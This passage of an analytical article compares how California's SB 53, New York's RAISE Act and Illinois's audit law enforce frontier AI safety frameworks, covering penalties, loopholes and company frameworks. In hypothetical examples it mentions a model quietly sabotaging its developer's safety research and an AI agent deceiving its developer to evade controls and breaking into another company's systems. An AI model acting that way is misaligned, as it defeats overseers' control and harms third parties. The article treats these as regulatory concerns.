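The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if people can find it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite the information's availability in a library, but not from a rival's chatbot. Even so, a company whose framework contains a competitor clause complies with the framework when it uses that clause.

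A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that, while the European maximum would be about $600 million. The Act doesn't specify whether one forbidden release is a single violation or many. It also gives the Attorney General no power to order a halt, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

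Legislators had considered stronger amendments to an earlier version of the bill, which would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and document their response, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted text requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results when they deploy a model. These summaries might reveal that a model crossed a threshold, but the law doesn't expressly require them to. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

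SB 53 does make one of the Seoul commitments legally binding, the duty to explain changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. A large developer that did this now would risk a penalty.

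However, a company doesn't have to publish its justification before acting on a change. It could delete its halt clause on 1 March, release the model that would have triggered the clause on 2 March, and publish its reasons on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old clause bound the company until it published the change, because the Act requires a company to publish its framework as well as comply with it. The company would reply that the 30-day period exists so that changes can take effect before publication. The Act's wording allows either reading.

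### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

A law that holds a company to its own framework gives the company a reason to write it vaguely. Suppose Company A promises not to release a model if more than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeed, and Company B promises to release models only with "appropriate" safeguards. Each releases a new model after finding that 1.2 per cent of attempts succeed against it. Company A has broken its framework and could owe $1 million. Company B can argue that its safeguards are appropriate, and could argue the same if 5 per cent of attempts succeeded.

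Anthropic describes how it complies with SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary safety policy.

The two documents differ on what counts as a catastrophe. The Compliance Framework uses the statutory definition, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy referred to large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that killed 200 people would meet the statutory definition but fall far short of the policy's examples.

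The legal definition is therefore broader on scale but narrower on how the harm comes about, because the harm has to arise from a single incident of a listed kind. The Responsible Scaling Policy also addresses sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. If a model quietly corrupted its developer's safety research, a prosecutor might struggle to connect that to any one incident.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic broke one, it could argue that SB 53 holds it only to its Compliance Framework. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy.

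The Attorney General could also rely on the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban isn't limited to the legal framework, so it would cover a false claim that Anthropic had delayed a model. It is less useful against a broken promise, because a promise the company intended to keep wasn't false when the company made it. The Act also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

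There is good reason to keep the documents separate, because a company penalized for every missed goal would probably publish fewer ambitious ones. But separating them also lets a company put its boldest promises where they are hardest to enforce.

OpenAI put a halt clause in its Frontier Governance Framework, its document for legal requirements. Breaking that clause could lead to a penalty in California, but the Attorney General would first have to prove that the model's risk exceeded a level that OpenAI itself sets.

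### New York gave up a ban on dangerous releases

New York came closest to imposing a legal duty to stop that didn't depend on a company's own safety framework. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original article, including the ban, and brought the law into line with California's.

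The governor had a point, since "unreasonable risk" doesn't give a company a test score to aim for. But courts regularly decide what is unreasonable in negligence cases. A company also couldn't have weakened the ban by rewriting its framework.

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, partly remedies vague drafting. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" thresholds and mitigations, whereas in California it must describe how it "approaches" them. If a company promised "appropriate" safeguards and never explained what they were, New York's Attorney General could argue that it had failed to publish a compliant document, which is a violation even if the company has broken no promise.

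Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write rules. The department could specify how much detail a threshold needs, but the Act doesn't require it to demand figures.

New York's penalties are somewhat higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

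The New York State Senate did keep a prohibition on developing, deploying or operating frontier models in the state, but it applies when a large developer hasn't filed a current disclosure statement or paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Whether a company may operate under this provision doesn't depend on how dangerous its model is.

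### What could an auditor find?

Illinois will require much the same framework as California from 1 January 2028, with annual independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audits a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Auditors must have access to the unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material they reasonably need. They report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a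 redacted copy.

If a company skipped a safety review that its framework requires before every release, an auditor with access to its records would probably discover this, while outsiders might never know. If the review took place and executives concluded that the risk was "sufficiently minimized", the auditor would have much less to check. The Act calls for an audit of compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough.

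An annual audit may also come too late to affect a release. If a company released a model in February 2028 and the auditor reported in December, customers would already have had the model for ten months. The auditor also has no power to block a release. The engrossed bill, an earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly, makes failure to obtain an audit a violation in itself and sets the same penalties as New York.

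### Who could act by the end of 2026?

As of December 2026, only the European Commission and California's Attorney General could seek penalties over a safety framework's content or a company's failure to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic said they paused that year because of their own concerns about safety and security, not because either authority ordered them to. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so even a duty to halt in it would be unenforceable.

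A penalty in California would be public, because the Attorney General has to sue to collect it, but the evidence that might lead to one is mostly confidential. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the companies' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's annual reports on incidents, which begin on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information.

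Some of the events that led companies to stop work in 2026 might not qualify for those reports. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody, the developer might have to report it, but only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would then normally have 15 days to report the incident, and the Act would not require it to stop using the model.

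The Attorney General may therefore have to rely on employees to report a broken promise. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the Act. If one of them saw executives release a model that had failed a review, they could report it to the Attorney General, and the company couldn't lawfully retaliate. A penalty would still depend on whether the company had written that a failed review must stop a release.
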